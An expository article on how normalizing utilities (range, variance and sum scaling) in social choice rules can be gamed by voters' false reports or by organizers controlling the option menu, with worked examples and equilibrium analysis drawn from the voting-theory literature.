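# Strategic Manipulation of Normalized Utilities through Reports and Option Menus

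## Why utilities are rescaled and where the rescaling can be gamed

Social choice theory studies rules that turn several people's preferences into one decision. Under many of these rules, each person gives every option a number, and the option with the highest total wins. The numbers must first be on a common scale. Normalization does this by using each person's own numbers to determine their scale, for instance by setting their best option to 1 and their worst to 0. The result depends on what people report and on the menu, which is the set of options the rule collects and scales numbers for. People can therefore gain influence by misreporting, and whoever controls the menu can shift influence from one person to another.

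### Utility has no natural zero or unit

A utility function assigns numbers to options to represent a person's preferences over those options and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to options. The person values a lottery at its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among lotteries satisfy a few consistency axioms has such a function.

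Suppose a town has one empty lot and five possible uses for it. Ana's utilities are 7 for a library, 5 for a pool, 4 for a park, 3 for a market and 1 for a car park. A coin toss between the library and the car park has an expected utility of 4, so Ana is indifferent between the toss and the park. Doubling all five numbers makes both worth 8, and adding 10 to each original number makes both worth 14, so she is still indifferent. Karni and Weymark (2024) note in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* that a utility function of this kind is unique only up to an increasing affine transform, so replacing every value t with a + bt, where b is positive, describes the same preferences.

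This freedom causes no trouble when we consider one person, but it does when we add utilities across people. Ben, who keeps a shop, has utilities of 7 for the market, 7 for the car park, 1 for the library and 0 for the pool and the park. Adding Ana's numbers to Ben's gives the market 10 and the library 8, so the market wins. If we double Ana's numbers, the library wins by 15 to 13, although nobody's preferences have changed. The town therefore can't use the raw totals to compare the options until the units are fixed.

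### Three formulas

Write u(x) for a person's utility for option x. The three normalizations that matter most here are:

- Range normalization: (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u), where min u and max u are the person's lowest and highest utilities on the menu.
- Variance normalization: (u(x) − mean u) / sd u, where sd u is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
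- Sum normalization: u(x) / (sum of u over the menu), for utilities that are never negative.

Ana's utilities have a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2 and a sum of 20, which gives the following scores.

| Option | Ana's utility | Range | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 7 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Pool | 5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Park | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Market | 3 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
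| Car park | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.05 |

Doubling Ana's utilities changes none of the three columns of scores. Adding 10 to each utility changes only the sum column. Her total utility rises to 70, and the gap between the library's and car park's scores shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.09. Sum normalization therefore needs either a meaningful zero or a convention that sets one. The economist Amartya Sen described a version that first sets the worst option's utility to 0. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, call sum normalization the most widely used assumption in research on distortion, which measures how much total utility a voting rule can lose when voters submit only rankings.

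A range score can be read as a lottery probability. Ana's score of 0.67 for the pool means that she is indifferent between the pool and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the library and a one-third chance of the car park. It does not follow that a score of 0.67 represents the same level of well-being for Ana as for Ben. Karni and Weymark treat equating the two as an ethical assumption, which counts people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they do not.

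Other assumptions can lead to other decisions. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) judges normalization methods by whether they give each party "equal say". The paper compares moral theories more than people, but the mathematics is the same. It objects that range normalization uses only the two extreme options to set the scale, which gives more say to someone who sorts the options into a good pile and a bad pile than to someone who sees a few extremes and a crowded middle. It tentatively prefers variance normalization. Ben is close to the two-pile case. The market beats the library by 1.33 to 1.14 under range normalization and by 0.62 to 0.42 under sum normalization, but the library wins by 0.89 to 0.72 under variance normalization.

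A person who is indifferent among all the options breaks two of the formulas. Their highest utility equals their lowest and the standard deviation is 0, so range and variance normalization both divide zero by zero. (Sum normalization fails only if every utility is 0; otherwise each option gets an equal share.) The usual fix is to treat such a person as a special case. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, assign this person 0 for every option, while Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, leaves the vote uncounted. The choice hardly matters, since adding the same constant to every option cannot change which one wins. The abrupt change in scores once the person has a preference matters more. If they come to like one option slightly more than the rest, range normalization gives that option 1 and all the others 0, just as it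 would if they liked it far more.

### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism is the rule that range-normalizes everyone's utilities and chooses the option with the highest total. Dhillon and Mertens named the rule and gave its best-known axiomatic defense in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), first circulated as a discussion paper in 1993. They weakened the conditions that Kenneth Arrow had proved jointly impossible to satisfy, and showed that only relative utilitarianism meets the weaker set. They did this mainly by letting social preferences depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

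The later *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) makes it easier to see where the equal weights come from. It starts from a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. If every person and the social planner satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the planner respects any preference on which nobody disagrees, then the planner must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights.

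Börgers and Choo read the weights off the planner's choices. Suppose the planner shifts a little probability from Ben's worst option to Ben's best. How much probability would have to move the other way for Ana, from best to worst, to leave the planner indifferent? That exchange rate shows how much the planner cares about Ben relative to Ana, and three axioms force it to equal 1:

- Separability: the rate between two people depends on their preferences alone, and not on anyone else's. Each person's weight can then depend only on that person's own preferences.
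- Invariance: the rate stays put when people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning options that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others. On a rich enough set of possible preferences, this makes each weight a constant.
- Anonymity: the planner treats people symmetrically, so the constants are equal.

The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it excludes anyone who is indifferent among all the options. It also assumes that the planner knows everyone's preferences, but a town council knows only what people write on the form.

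### The reports and the menu

Normalization stops people from dominating a decision by reporting enormous numbers. If the council added raw numbers, Ana could multiply all her utilities by a thousand and decide the matter alone. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, lists preventing this among the reasons for normalizing. But the formulas cancel only changes that stretch or shift all of a person's numbers together. Changes to only some of the numbers, or to the set of options, can still affect the result.

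When everyone reports honestly, relative utilitarianism selects the market, with a total of 1.33 against 1.14 for the library. Ana prefers the library and can change the result by reporting a utility of 1 for the market instead of the true 3. This moves the market to the bottom of Ana's scale, so its rescaled utility for Ana drops from 0.33 to 0. The market's total falls to 1, and the library wins.

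Now suppose Ana and Ben both report honestly, but a clerk removes the car park from the list. The market is now Ana's worst option, so it again scores 0, and the library again wins by 1.14 to 1. The false report produced the same totals by lowering the market to the bottom of Ana's scale, whereas removing the car park raises the bottom of the scale instead.

The car park could not win, because Ana likes it less than the market and Ben likes it no better. An option is dominated if some other option matches or beats it for everyone. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes this sensitivity to adding or deleting dominated options and credits Arrow with noticing it in 1951. The rule fails independence of irrelevant options, the condition that a choice between two options should not depend on a third.

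Switching formulas does not obviously help. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* claims, without proof at that point, that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and is not a dictatorship is vulnerable both to lying and to the influence of irrelevant options.

### Who does the manipulating

Ana acted alone and could change only her own report, which is rarely enough in a large group. Suppose a town has a hundred people with Ana's preferences and a hundred with Ben's. If everyone reports honestly, the market's total is about 133.3 and the library's is about 114.3. Each false report like Ana's lowers the market's total by a third of a point, so at least fifty-eight people must misreport for the library to win. Forming such a coalition is partly a problem of organization, since each member has to trust the others to go through with it.

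The clerk needs no false reports. Computer scientists call this kind of interference control, meaning that the organizer of a vote changes its structure in order to change its outcome. Menton counts as organizers both the chair of an ordinary election and a system designer who adjusts the parameters of an automated decision. Choosing the formula is also control, because a clerk who knew Ana's and Ben's preferences could get the library built by announcing variance normalization and leaving the menu alone. So is choosing the reference set, the options over which the rule computes each person's scale, in schemes where that set may differ from the options on offer. Peitler and Schlag warn that in one such scheme, a planner free to handpick the set could justify nearly any decision.

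A participant's false report, like Ana's, is private and hard to prove. An organizer's menu and formula are public, so people can argue about them or fix them in advance, although a short menu may not arouse suspicion.

### Strategyproofness

The standard test of a rule's resistance to false reports is strategyproofness. Let f be a rule that takes everyone's reports and returns an option, or a lottery over options. Let u be person i's true utility function, v any other report that i could submit, and r the reports of everyone else. The rule is strategyproof if

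expected u of f(u, r) ≥ expected u of f(v, r)

for every person i and every possible u, v and r. Both sides use the true utilities u to judge the result, and only the report differs. Because the inequality must hold for every r, an honest person never has to guess what the others will do. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, use the same condition under the name "truthful-in-expectation".

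Relative utilitarianism fails the test because a single counterexample is enough, and Ana's report about the market is one. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that range voting, where voters give each option any score in a fixed interval and the highest total wins, fails in the same way. With only two options, however, range normalization gives each person's preferred option 1 and the other 0. Adding the scores then amounts to a majority vote, and nobody gains by voting for the option they like less.

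Strategyproofness rules out gains from misreporting by one person acting alone. A coalition may still profit under a strategyproof rule, and the condition does not cover changes to the option menu. Even so, it is very demanding. Aanund Hylland proved that with three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that always choose a unanimous favorite are random dictatorships, which draw one person by lot and choose that person's favorite.

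## How a single false report gains influence

To see how much room for false reports normalization leaves, take three people, Ann, Bob and Cal, with these utilities for three options.

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

The raw totals are 1.7 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.0 for C, so B wins. Ann prefers A, and without normalization she could make it win by multiplying her numbers by anything above 2. Bob could respond with a larger multiplier of his own, and nothing in the rule would stop them from escalating further.

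Aziz calls preventing this kind of influence the "strategic" justification for normalizing. In his example of dividing goods, a rule that maximizes total utility gives every item to a person who reports the highest number for each one. A rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off person instead favors whoever shrinks their numbers most. A rule that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities needs no protection against rescaling, since doubling one person's numbers doubles the product for every option.

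Aziz describes these manipulations as "trivial", and they are only a small part of what a person can misreport. A report on m options contains m numbers. Range and variance normalization fix the zero and the unit, which leaves m − 2 numbers free. With two options that is none, and all a person can misstate is which option they prefer. Sum normalization fixes only the unit, so it leaves room for exaggeration even between two options. Someone whose utilities are 1 and 0.9 gets scores of 0.53 and 0.47 by reporting honestly, and scores of 1 and 0 by claiming that the second option is worthless. (Sen's version, which sets the worst option to 0 first, closes this gap.)

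Ann has three options and her worst is already at 0, so the only number she can still misstate is how far up B lies between C and A.

### One lie under three scalings

Suppose Ann reports (1, 0, 0), pretending that B is as bad as C. Bob and Cal report honestly.

| Scaling | Ann's report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | honest | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.00 | B |
| Range | false | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A |
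| Variance | honest | 0.23 | 0.69 | −0.92 | B |
| Variance | false | 0.61 | −0.34 | −0.27 | A |
| Sum | honest | 1.03 | 1.41 | 0.56 | B |
| Sum | false | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.56 | A |

The lie works under all three, and Ann gets an outcome worth 1 to her instead of 0.7. Under range normalization, feigning indifference between B and C also exaggerates how much she prefers A to B. The gap between A and B (truthfully 0.3) and the gap between B and C (truthfully 0.7) must add up to 1, so she can widen one only by narrowing the other. Her false report gives her full influence between A and B but none between B and C. If she were more worried about C, she could instead report (1, 1, 0), which would put her full weight behind B against C and give up any say between A and B.

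Under range normalization, only B's score changes. Under sum normalization, the 0.41 that Ann takes from B goes to A, so the gap between them widens by 0.82. Under variance normalization, A rises by 0.38 and B falls by 1.03, but C also rises by 0.65. This puts C's total above B's, which Ann won't like.

Ann doesn't need to report 0 for B. If she keeps A at 1 and C at 0, A wins as long as her number for B is below about 0.49 under range normalization, 0.52 under variance normalization or 0.29 under sum normalization. A report of (1, 0.45, 0) would look like an ordinary opinion and still elect A under range or variance normalization.

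### The best report in a large group

Ann could tailor her lie because she knew what Bob and Cal would report. In a large group, she would have only beliefs about which options might nearly tie. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, modeled voters who act on their preferences and their perceptions of which pairs of options are in contention. Weber, in *Approval Voting* (1995), describes the decision an individual voter faces, and the same reasoning applies to all three scalings.

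Let u_x be Ann's true utility for option x, and let r_x be the score that x receives from her report after rescaling. Let p_xy be the chance that x and y are nearly tied for first place. If r_x is larger than r_y, Ann's report can change the winner from y to x, and the chance that it does is proportional to p_xy(r_x − r_y). The change is worth u_x − u_y to her. If r_y is larger, her report can change the winner from x to y instead; both differences switch sign and their product is the same. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to

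the sum, over all pairs, of p_xy (r_x − r_y)(u_x − u_y).

Collecting the terms that contain each score turns this into

the sum, over all options, of g_x r_x, where g_x = the sum over y of p_xy (u_x − u_y).

g_x, which Weber calls the option's prospective ranking, measures how much Ann gains from each extra point she gives to x. It depends on her true utilities and her beliefs, not on her report. The g values add up to zero because each pair of options adds to one the same amount it subtracts from the other.

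Suppose Ann thinks that, if any pair is close, the chances are 0.6 that it is A and B, 0.2 that it is A and C, and 0.2 that it is B and C. Then:

- g_A = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.38
- g_B = 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.04
- g_C = 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.7) = −0.34

Points given to B do Ann slight harm on balance, although she likes B quite well, because B's likeliest close rival is A.

The derivation assumes that Ann cares only about which option wins and wants to maximize expected utility. It also assumes that near-ties among three or more options are rare enough to ignore, and that her chance of tipping a close pair is proportional to the difference between the scores she gives the two options. The last assumption is a poor approximation with three people, but it is reasonable with thousands of other reports. The gap between two totals can then take so many values that the chance of it being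 small enough for Ann to reverse grows in proportion to the difference between her scores.

### Range normalization: only 0s and 1s

Under range normalization, every score lies between 0 and 1. To maximize the sum of g_x r_x, Ann gives 1 to each option whose g is positive and 0 to each option whose g is negative. Her best report here is (1, 0, 0), which has a gain of 0.38, compared with 0.352 for the honest report and 0.34 for (1, 1, 0). The honest report's gain falls between the other two because the gain changes linearly as B's score goes from 0 to 1, so one of those endpoints is always at least as good as any score between them.

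Ann should give B a 0 if 0.3 p_AB is greater than 0.7 p_BC, that is, if a near-tie between A and B is more than 7/3 times as likely as one between B and C. Otherwise she should give B a 1. A small change in her beliefs near that ratio can move B's score from one end of the scale to the other.

If all pairs are equally likely to be close, g_x is proportional to the difference between u_x and the average of Ann's utilities. Her average is 0.57, so she gives 1 to every option above that, including B. Smith (2009) proves a more general version in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*. If the chance of a tie between two options is proportional to the product of their chances of winning, the cutoff is the expected utility of the winner. If Ann thinks A, B and C have winning chances of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the expected utility is 0.78 and B gets 0. If she thinks the chances are 30, 40 and 30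 percent, it is 0.58 and B gets 1.

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, finds an even simpler rule for ballots that allow only 0s and 1s. He assumes that each vote has a small chance of going unrecorded. As the electorate grows, some near-ties become vastly more likely than others, and any trailing option's most likely near-tie is with the leader. A voter should then approve every option they prefer to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner only if they prefer it to the expected runner-up. If Ann expects B to win, she approves only A when she expects A to come second, and both A and B when she expects C to come second. The strength of her preferences no longer affects her vote, although collecting that information was one reason for asking for numbers.

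Dhillon and Mertens expected something similar of relative utilitarianism. They remarked that, except perhaps in very small groups, people would find it most effective to score each option either 0 or 1, which seems to make the rule approval voting in practice.

With three options, this sort of lie creates false ties in a person's ranking but never reverses it, because the favorite's g can't be negative and the least-liked option's g can't be positive. With four options, the lie can reverse part of the ranking. Weber considers a voter who prefers W to X to Y to Z and believes the close pair is equally likely to be W and X or Y and Z. That voter does best by giving 1 to W and Y and 0 to X and Z, which ranks Y above X. Weber shows that such a reversal can't happen if the relative chances of any two options being in contention are the same against every other rival, an assumption he calls "not-unreasonable".

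### Sum normalization: everything on one option

Under sum normalization, Ann has one point to divide among the options. Any share she puts on option x gains her that share of g_x, so she puts the whole point on the option with the highest g. With the beliefs above, that option is A, and she gains 0.38, compared with about 0.21 if she reports honestly.

The option with the highest g may not be Ann's favorite. If only B and C could be close, g_A is 0 and g_B is the highest, so Ann gives everything to B and nothing to A. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, reaches the same conclusion about cumulative voting, in which each voter divides a fixed number of points. In a large electorate, the best strategy is to give all the points to whichever of the two front-runners the voter prefers, as under ordinary one-vote ballots. Under range normalization, by contrast,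 Ann can give B full support against C while still giving A a 1.

### Variance normalization: scores proportional to g

If scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their squares add up to m, the number of options. With that total fixed, the sum of g_x r_x is largest when the scores are proportional to g. Ann's best scores are then about 1.29, −0.14 and −1.15, which she can get by reporting (1, 0.42, 0).

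The formulas confine the scores to different shapes. Range and sum normalization produce flat-sided shapes, on which a sum like this one always reaches its highest value at a corner. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that variance normalization puts every person at the same straight-line distance from complete indifference, so the scores lie on a sphere. Because a sphere has no corners, the best point moves smoothly as g changes.

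Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* reprints a passage from the statistician Samuel Merrill's 1988 book about a voting system he designed around this property. Voters rate candidates from 0 to 100, and the system converts each voter's ratings to standard scores, which is variance normalization. Merrill compares two ballots for a voter with utilities of 100, 70, 50 and 0, assuming that every pair of candidates is equally likely to tie. If the system adds the ratings directly, the exaggerated ballot (100, 100, 0, 0) has an expected value of 4,000 and the honest one 3,533. With standard scores, the honest ballot has an expected value of 97.1 and the exaggerated one 80. This is because ratings in the middle lower the standard deviation, and dividing by a smaller number stretches the voter's scores.

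Honesty is the best possible report in that case. With equal tie chances, g_x is proportional to u_x minus the mean utility, so scores proportional to g are exactly the scores that the true utilities produce. James Coleman derived an equivalent procedure in 1982 by asking which transformation of the votes would make honest voting optimal.

Equal tie chances are a strong assumption, though. Weber uses it for voters who know nothing about what others intend, such as members of a professional society choosing among eminent nominees. The assumption fails once there are polls. Merrill says that the best ratings "may not be exactly in proportion to utilities" when the chances differ, but this understates the effect. Suppose Ann believes that only A and B can be close. Then g_A and g_B are equal and opposite and g_C is 0, so her best report puts C halfway between the other two, at (1, 0, 0.5). Any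 distance from the middle would use up some of the fixed sum of squares on C, which she believes can't be in a close race. Her report now ranks C, her least favorite option, above B, which she values at 0.7.

A less extreme belief can also reverse a ranking. Weber gives a voter with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 tie chances of 0.7 for the first and second candidates, 0.2 for the first and third, and 0.1 for the second and third. The g values are 5.5, −3.0 and −2.5. He uses this example to show that a strategic voter under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, would put the worst candidate second. Variance normalization produces the same reversal because the scores follow g. Under range normalization, the voter would give the second and third candidates 0 each, which ties them but doesn't reverse their order.

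The next table shows Ann's best report under four different beliefs. "Any" means that the number makes no difference to her expected gain.

| Pairs Ann thinks may be close | Range | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally likely | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.7, 0 (the truth) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A–B 0.6, A–C 0.2, B–C 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.42, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Only A–B | 1, 0, any | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Only B–C | any, 1, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

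How much Ann gains by lying rather than reporting honestly depends on how far apart the contested options are in her own utilities. In the second row, she gets 95 percent of the best possible gain by reporting honestly under variance normalization, and the crude lie (1, 0, 0) gets her less. In the third row, the two contested options are close together in her true utilities, and lying multiplies her influence over the choice between them by 3.3 under range normalization, 3.4 under variance normalization and 5.7 under sum normalization. Variance normalization discourages lying when people know little about each other, but in a race with two known front-runners Ann gains slightly more from lying under it than under range normalization.

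### When the lie backfires

Ann's gain from a false report depends on her beliefs being right. In the three-person group under range normalization, she might misjudge Bob, whose real utilities are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 for C. If Ann is honest, B still wins, with 1.70 against 1.40 for C and 1.29 for A. If she reports (1, 0, 0), B drops to 1.00 and C wins. By trying to get A, which is worth 1 to her, she loses B, which is worth 0.7.

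If these are the only two possibilities for Bob, the false report gains 0.3 when Ann is right and loses 0.7 when she is wrong. It does better than an honest report on average only if the chance of being wrong is below 30 percent, which reflects the same 7-to-3 ratio as before. The false report also backfires under variance normalization. Under sum normalization it happens to succeed, because the points Ann takes from B go to A and lift it past B, while C stays last.

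Ann would have been safer telling a smaller lie, such as (1, 0.45, 0) under range normalization. A then wins by 1.49 to 1.45 if she is right about Bob, and B beats C by 1.45 to 1.40 if she is wrong. The rule about 0s and 1s doesn't apply here because it assumes a large group, where influence grows smoothly with the score. In a group of three, a single threshold may matter, and a middling score can fall on the right side of that threshold in both cases.

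Smith's 2005 paper has similar examples. In one, a voter faces one opponent whose ballot is known and another who votes at random, and values the three candidates at 1, 0.832 and 0. Over 25 million simulated elections, giving the middle candidate 1 or 0 produced an average utility of about 0.835 or 0.836. The honest score of 0.83 produced 0.844, and a score of 0.58 produced 0.851. Exaggerating to either extreme was worse than honesty, and the best report was dishonest but improved on the honest result by less than one percent.

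In a large group, the damage from a wrong belief depends on the normalization. Suppose Ann is sure that only A and B are in contention, but the close contest turns out to be between B and C. Under sum normalization she has given both B and C 0, so her report has no effect on a contest she cares about. The same is true under range normalization if she gave C a 0. Under variance normalization, her report of (1, 0, 0.5) puts C 1.22 points above B, which helps her worst option to win. In the three-person group, with Bob's and Cal's original utilities, a report of (1, 0, 0) elects A under variance normalization, but (1, 0, 0.5) gives C 0.433 and A 0.422, so C wins.

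Ann's best report depends on what she believes about the race, so someone can change it without changing what she wants. Myerson and Weber distinguish campaigning that aims to change voters' preferences from campaigning that aims only to change their view of who can win. A poll showing C far behind would make Ann abandon B under any of the three scalings. Her beliefs are also about other people's reports, and those people may be choosing theirs in the same way, so everyone's beliefs have to be consistent with the result they jointly produce.

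## What happens in elections when everyone exaggerates

Suppose 40 percent of the people in a town share Ann's utilities for A, B and C, 35 percent share Bob's and 25 percent share Cal's. If everyone reports honestly under relative utilitarianism, B wins with 63 points per hundred people, against 54.1 for A and 25 for C. But they all have the same reasons to exaggerate that Ann had. Game theorists predict what they will do together by looking for an equilibrium, a set of reports in which each person's report is a best reply to everyone else's.

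The standard version of this idea, Nash equilibrium, rules out almost no result in a large election. Suppose the town has a thousand people and all of them give 1 to C and 0 to A and B. C leads by 1,000 points, and one person can cut that lead by at most 2. Since no one can change the result alone, every report is a best reply, and this is a Nash equilibrium even though three-quarters of the town like C least. By the same argument, an option that everyone likes least could win in equilibrium.

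### Beliefs that the result confirms

Myerson and Weber avoid this problem by assuming that voters never treat the chance of a near-tie as exactly zero. Voters use the expected-gain formula from the previous section to choose the report that would serve them best if a near-tie occurred, and their beliefs about near-ties must be consistent with the result their reports produce.

In the model, everyone shares the same near-tie chances p_xy. These must satisfy an ordering condition. If option x has a higher expected total than option y, then for any third option z,

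p_yz ≤ ε p_xz,

where ε is a small positive number. A weaker option is therefore much less likely than a stronger one to be in a close race with z. A set of reports is a voting equilibrium if, for every positive ε, however small, some near-tie chances satisfy this condition and make everyone's report a best reply. Myerson and Weber proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists. When one option leads and another is clearly second, a near-tie between those two becomes vastly more likely than any other as ε shrinks.

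Suppose the town uses range normalization and a poll shows B first and C second. People like Ann give 1 to A, and to B to stop C. People like Bob give 1 to B alone. People like Cal give 1 to C, and to A because they prefer A to B. Per hundred people, B gets 75 points, A gets 65 and C gets 25. A is now second instead of C, so the poll was wrong about which race is close. Once people expect a close race between A and B, those like Ann drop B and the totals become 65 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C. A and B are now the top two, as people expected, so the process stops and A wins.

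This is the only voting equilibrium in the town. C gets 25 points whatever people believe, because only people like Cal ever gain by supporting it. A always gets at least 40 and B at least 35 from the people who like them best. C therefore finishes last, so everyone must expect the close race to be between A and B.

A also beats both rivals in head-to-head majority votes, by 65 to 35 against B and 75 to 25 against C. When people give only 0s and 1s and no totals tie, the leader's total is the share of people who prefer it to the runner-up, and every other option's total is the share who prefer that option to the leader. If nobody is indifferent, the runner-up's total must be less than half, and so must every total below it. The leader would therefore win a majority against any other option, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, some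 totals must tie in equilibrium.

### Why a finer scale stops mattering

In the town's equilibrium, people gave only 0s and 1s, although they could have given B a 0.7. Dhillon and Mertens had remarked that relative utilitarianism would probably turn into approval voting in this way. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, proved this for large elections using Myerson and Weber's model.

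Their theorem covers additive rules, under which people give points to options and the highest total wins. Such a rule is defined by its list of permitted ballots, which they take to be finite (whole scores from 0 to 100, for example). They sort the ballots into three kinds:

- An abstention ballot gives every option the same number of points.
- An interior ballot is a weighted average of other permitted ballots, and is not an abstention.
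- An extremal ballot is any other ballot.

Ann's honest report of (1, 0.7, 0) is interior because it equals 70 percent of (1, 1, 0) plus 30 percent of (1, 0, 0). Any range-normalized report can likewise be written as a weighted average of reports that contain only 0s and 1s. The extremal ballots under range normalization are therefore the ballots of approval voting, except those that approve everything or nothing.

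Núñez and Laslier first subtract a constant from each ballot so that its lowest score is 0. They then prove that two rules are strategically equivalent if they have the same extremal ballots, or if one rule's set of extremal ballots is a scaled copy of the other's. This means that every equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other, with the same likely winners and the same beliefs about near-ties.

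The proof works because a person's expected gain is linear in the points they give. Suppose (1, 0.7, 0) is a best reply for everyone like Ann. Its gain is a weighted average of the gains from (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so both of those must also be best replies. If one were better than the average, she would switch to it. If 70 percent of these people instead submit the extremal ballot (1, 1, 0) and 30 percent submit (1, 0, 0), every option's total stays the same, so the same beliefs remain justified and everyone else's report is still a best reply. Repeating this for each group removes all the interior ballots without changing who wins. Stretching the remaining ballots multiplies all totals and gains by the same number, so nobody's best choice changes.

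The theorem doesn't require everyone to exaggerate. People who are exactly indifferent between two extreme reports may submit something in between, but the election can't produce a winner that approval voting would not also allow. It follows that a 0-to-100 scale, a 0-to-10 scale and a simple yes or no are equivalent in a large election of strategic voters. Núñez and Laslier also show that adding more permitted ballots to any additive rule, while keeping the same maximum score, eventually makes it equivalent to approval voting. (For rules that award fixed points by rank, such as the Borda count, they prove the converse as well: two of these are equivalent only if their points are the same after rescaling.)

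### Sum and variance scaling

Sum normalization works like cumulative voting, where the most extreme ballots put every point on one option. Núñez and Laslier prove that cumulative voting is strategically equivalent to plurality voting, where each person votes for a single option.

This leaves the town with more than one equilibrium, because either of two expectations would come true. If everyone expects a close race between A and B, A wins by 65 to 35 and C gets nothing. If everyone expects a close race between B and C, people like Ann put all their points on B, which wins by 75 to 25 while A gets nothing. Núñez and Laslier prove that, when nobody is indifferent between options, any option can win in some equilibrium unless it loses to every other option head-to-head. Here that excludes only C. Whether A or B wins depends on which race people expect, and an early poll could settle that. Myerson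 and Weber found a similar contrast when they let three candidates choose their political positions. Approval voting led to a winner at the median of the voters' positions, while plurality voting put little restriction on where the winner stood.

There appears to be no published equilibrium analysis of variance-normalized voting. The equivalence theorem doesn't simplify such an analysis, because the scores lie on a sphere, where no point is an average of other points. Every one of the infinitely many possible reports is therefore extremal.

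The usual account of two front-runners fails in the town. If everyone believes that only A and B can be close, each person's best report puts one of them as high as possible, the other as low as possible and C halfway between, so C gets exactly 0 from everybody. The totals per hundred people are about 36.7 for A, 0 for C and −36.7 for B. B therefore finishes last and C second, which contradicts the belief. If everyone instead expects a close race between A and C, B comes second, which contradicts that belief too.

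Applying Myerson and Weber's conditions in the limit of small ε gives an equilibrium in which A wins and B and C tie for second. It requires people to believe that a near-tie has about a 69 percent chance of being between A and B, and is otherwise between A and C. The totals are then about 13.0 for A and −6.5 for each of the others. Honest reports would have given 35.9 to B, 16.7 to A and −52.5 to C. Strategic reporting under variance normalization therefore makes A win instead of B, as it did under range normalization, and also raises C, the town's least popular option, to a tie with B. This is one example and may have other equilibria, but it suggests that the smooth incentives of variance normalization do not guarantee better results when everyone responds to them.

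### Groups small enough to count

The equivalence theorem doesn't hold in small groups, where a middling score can be the best report, as it was for Ann when she was unsure about Bob.

Núñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters and three candidates, where each voter can give each candidate 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Voters | Utilities | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
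| 4 and 5 | 0, 6, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 6 | 0, 0, 2 |
| 7 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 2 or 0, 1, 2 or 0, 2, 2, each with chance 1/3 |

The first and third candidates get 6 points each, and the second gets 4, 5 or 6 depending on voter 7. Voter 4 likes the second candidate best and the first least. If ties are broken by lot, voter 4 gets an expected utility of 1.11 by giving the third candidate 1 point. Giving 0 points yields only 1 because the first candidate wins too often, and giving 2 points also yields 1 because the third candidate is then certain to win.

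The middling report is voter 4's unique best reply, and the equilibrium survives a standard test in which everyone has a small chance of making a mistake. But an earlier version of the paper, *Overstating*, reports that allowing more grades does not significantly change which candidates can win in small electorates. So people may have a reason to report moderately even if doing so has little effect on the result.

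### Averaging positions on a line

Near-ties matter in these models because an election has a single winner. If the outcome is an average, every report moves it a little, and the effect of exaggeration is easier to trace. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) studies a group that chooses a point between 0 and 1. Each person has an ideal point and likes the outcome less the further it moves from that point in either direction. The outcome is the weighted average of the reports. Several tax systems work like this. In France, firms pay a training tax but choose which institutions receive it, so the division of the money is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much each pays.

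Let S be the weighted sum of everyone else's reports, w a person's weight and b that person's ideal. By reporting something between 0 and 1, the person can put the outcome anywhere from S to S + w. The best report is:

- 1, if b is above S + w
- 0, if b is below S
- (b − S)/w otherwise, which makes the outcome exactly b.

In a large group, w is tiny, so almost everyone is in one of the first two cases. Renault and Trannoy note that this fits the training tax, since small firms typically give their whole payment to one institution although they may split it.

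Suppose five council members with equal weights must decide what share of a budget goes to parks. Their ideals are 10, 20, 30, 90 and 100 percent. Honest reports would give an average of 50. If the three members who want less than that each report 0 and the other two report 100, the outcome is 40. No member can then move the outcome closer to their ideal, because those who want less already report 0 and those who want more already report 100.

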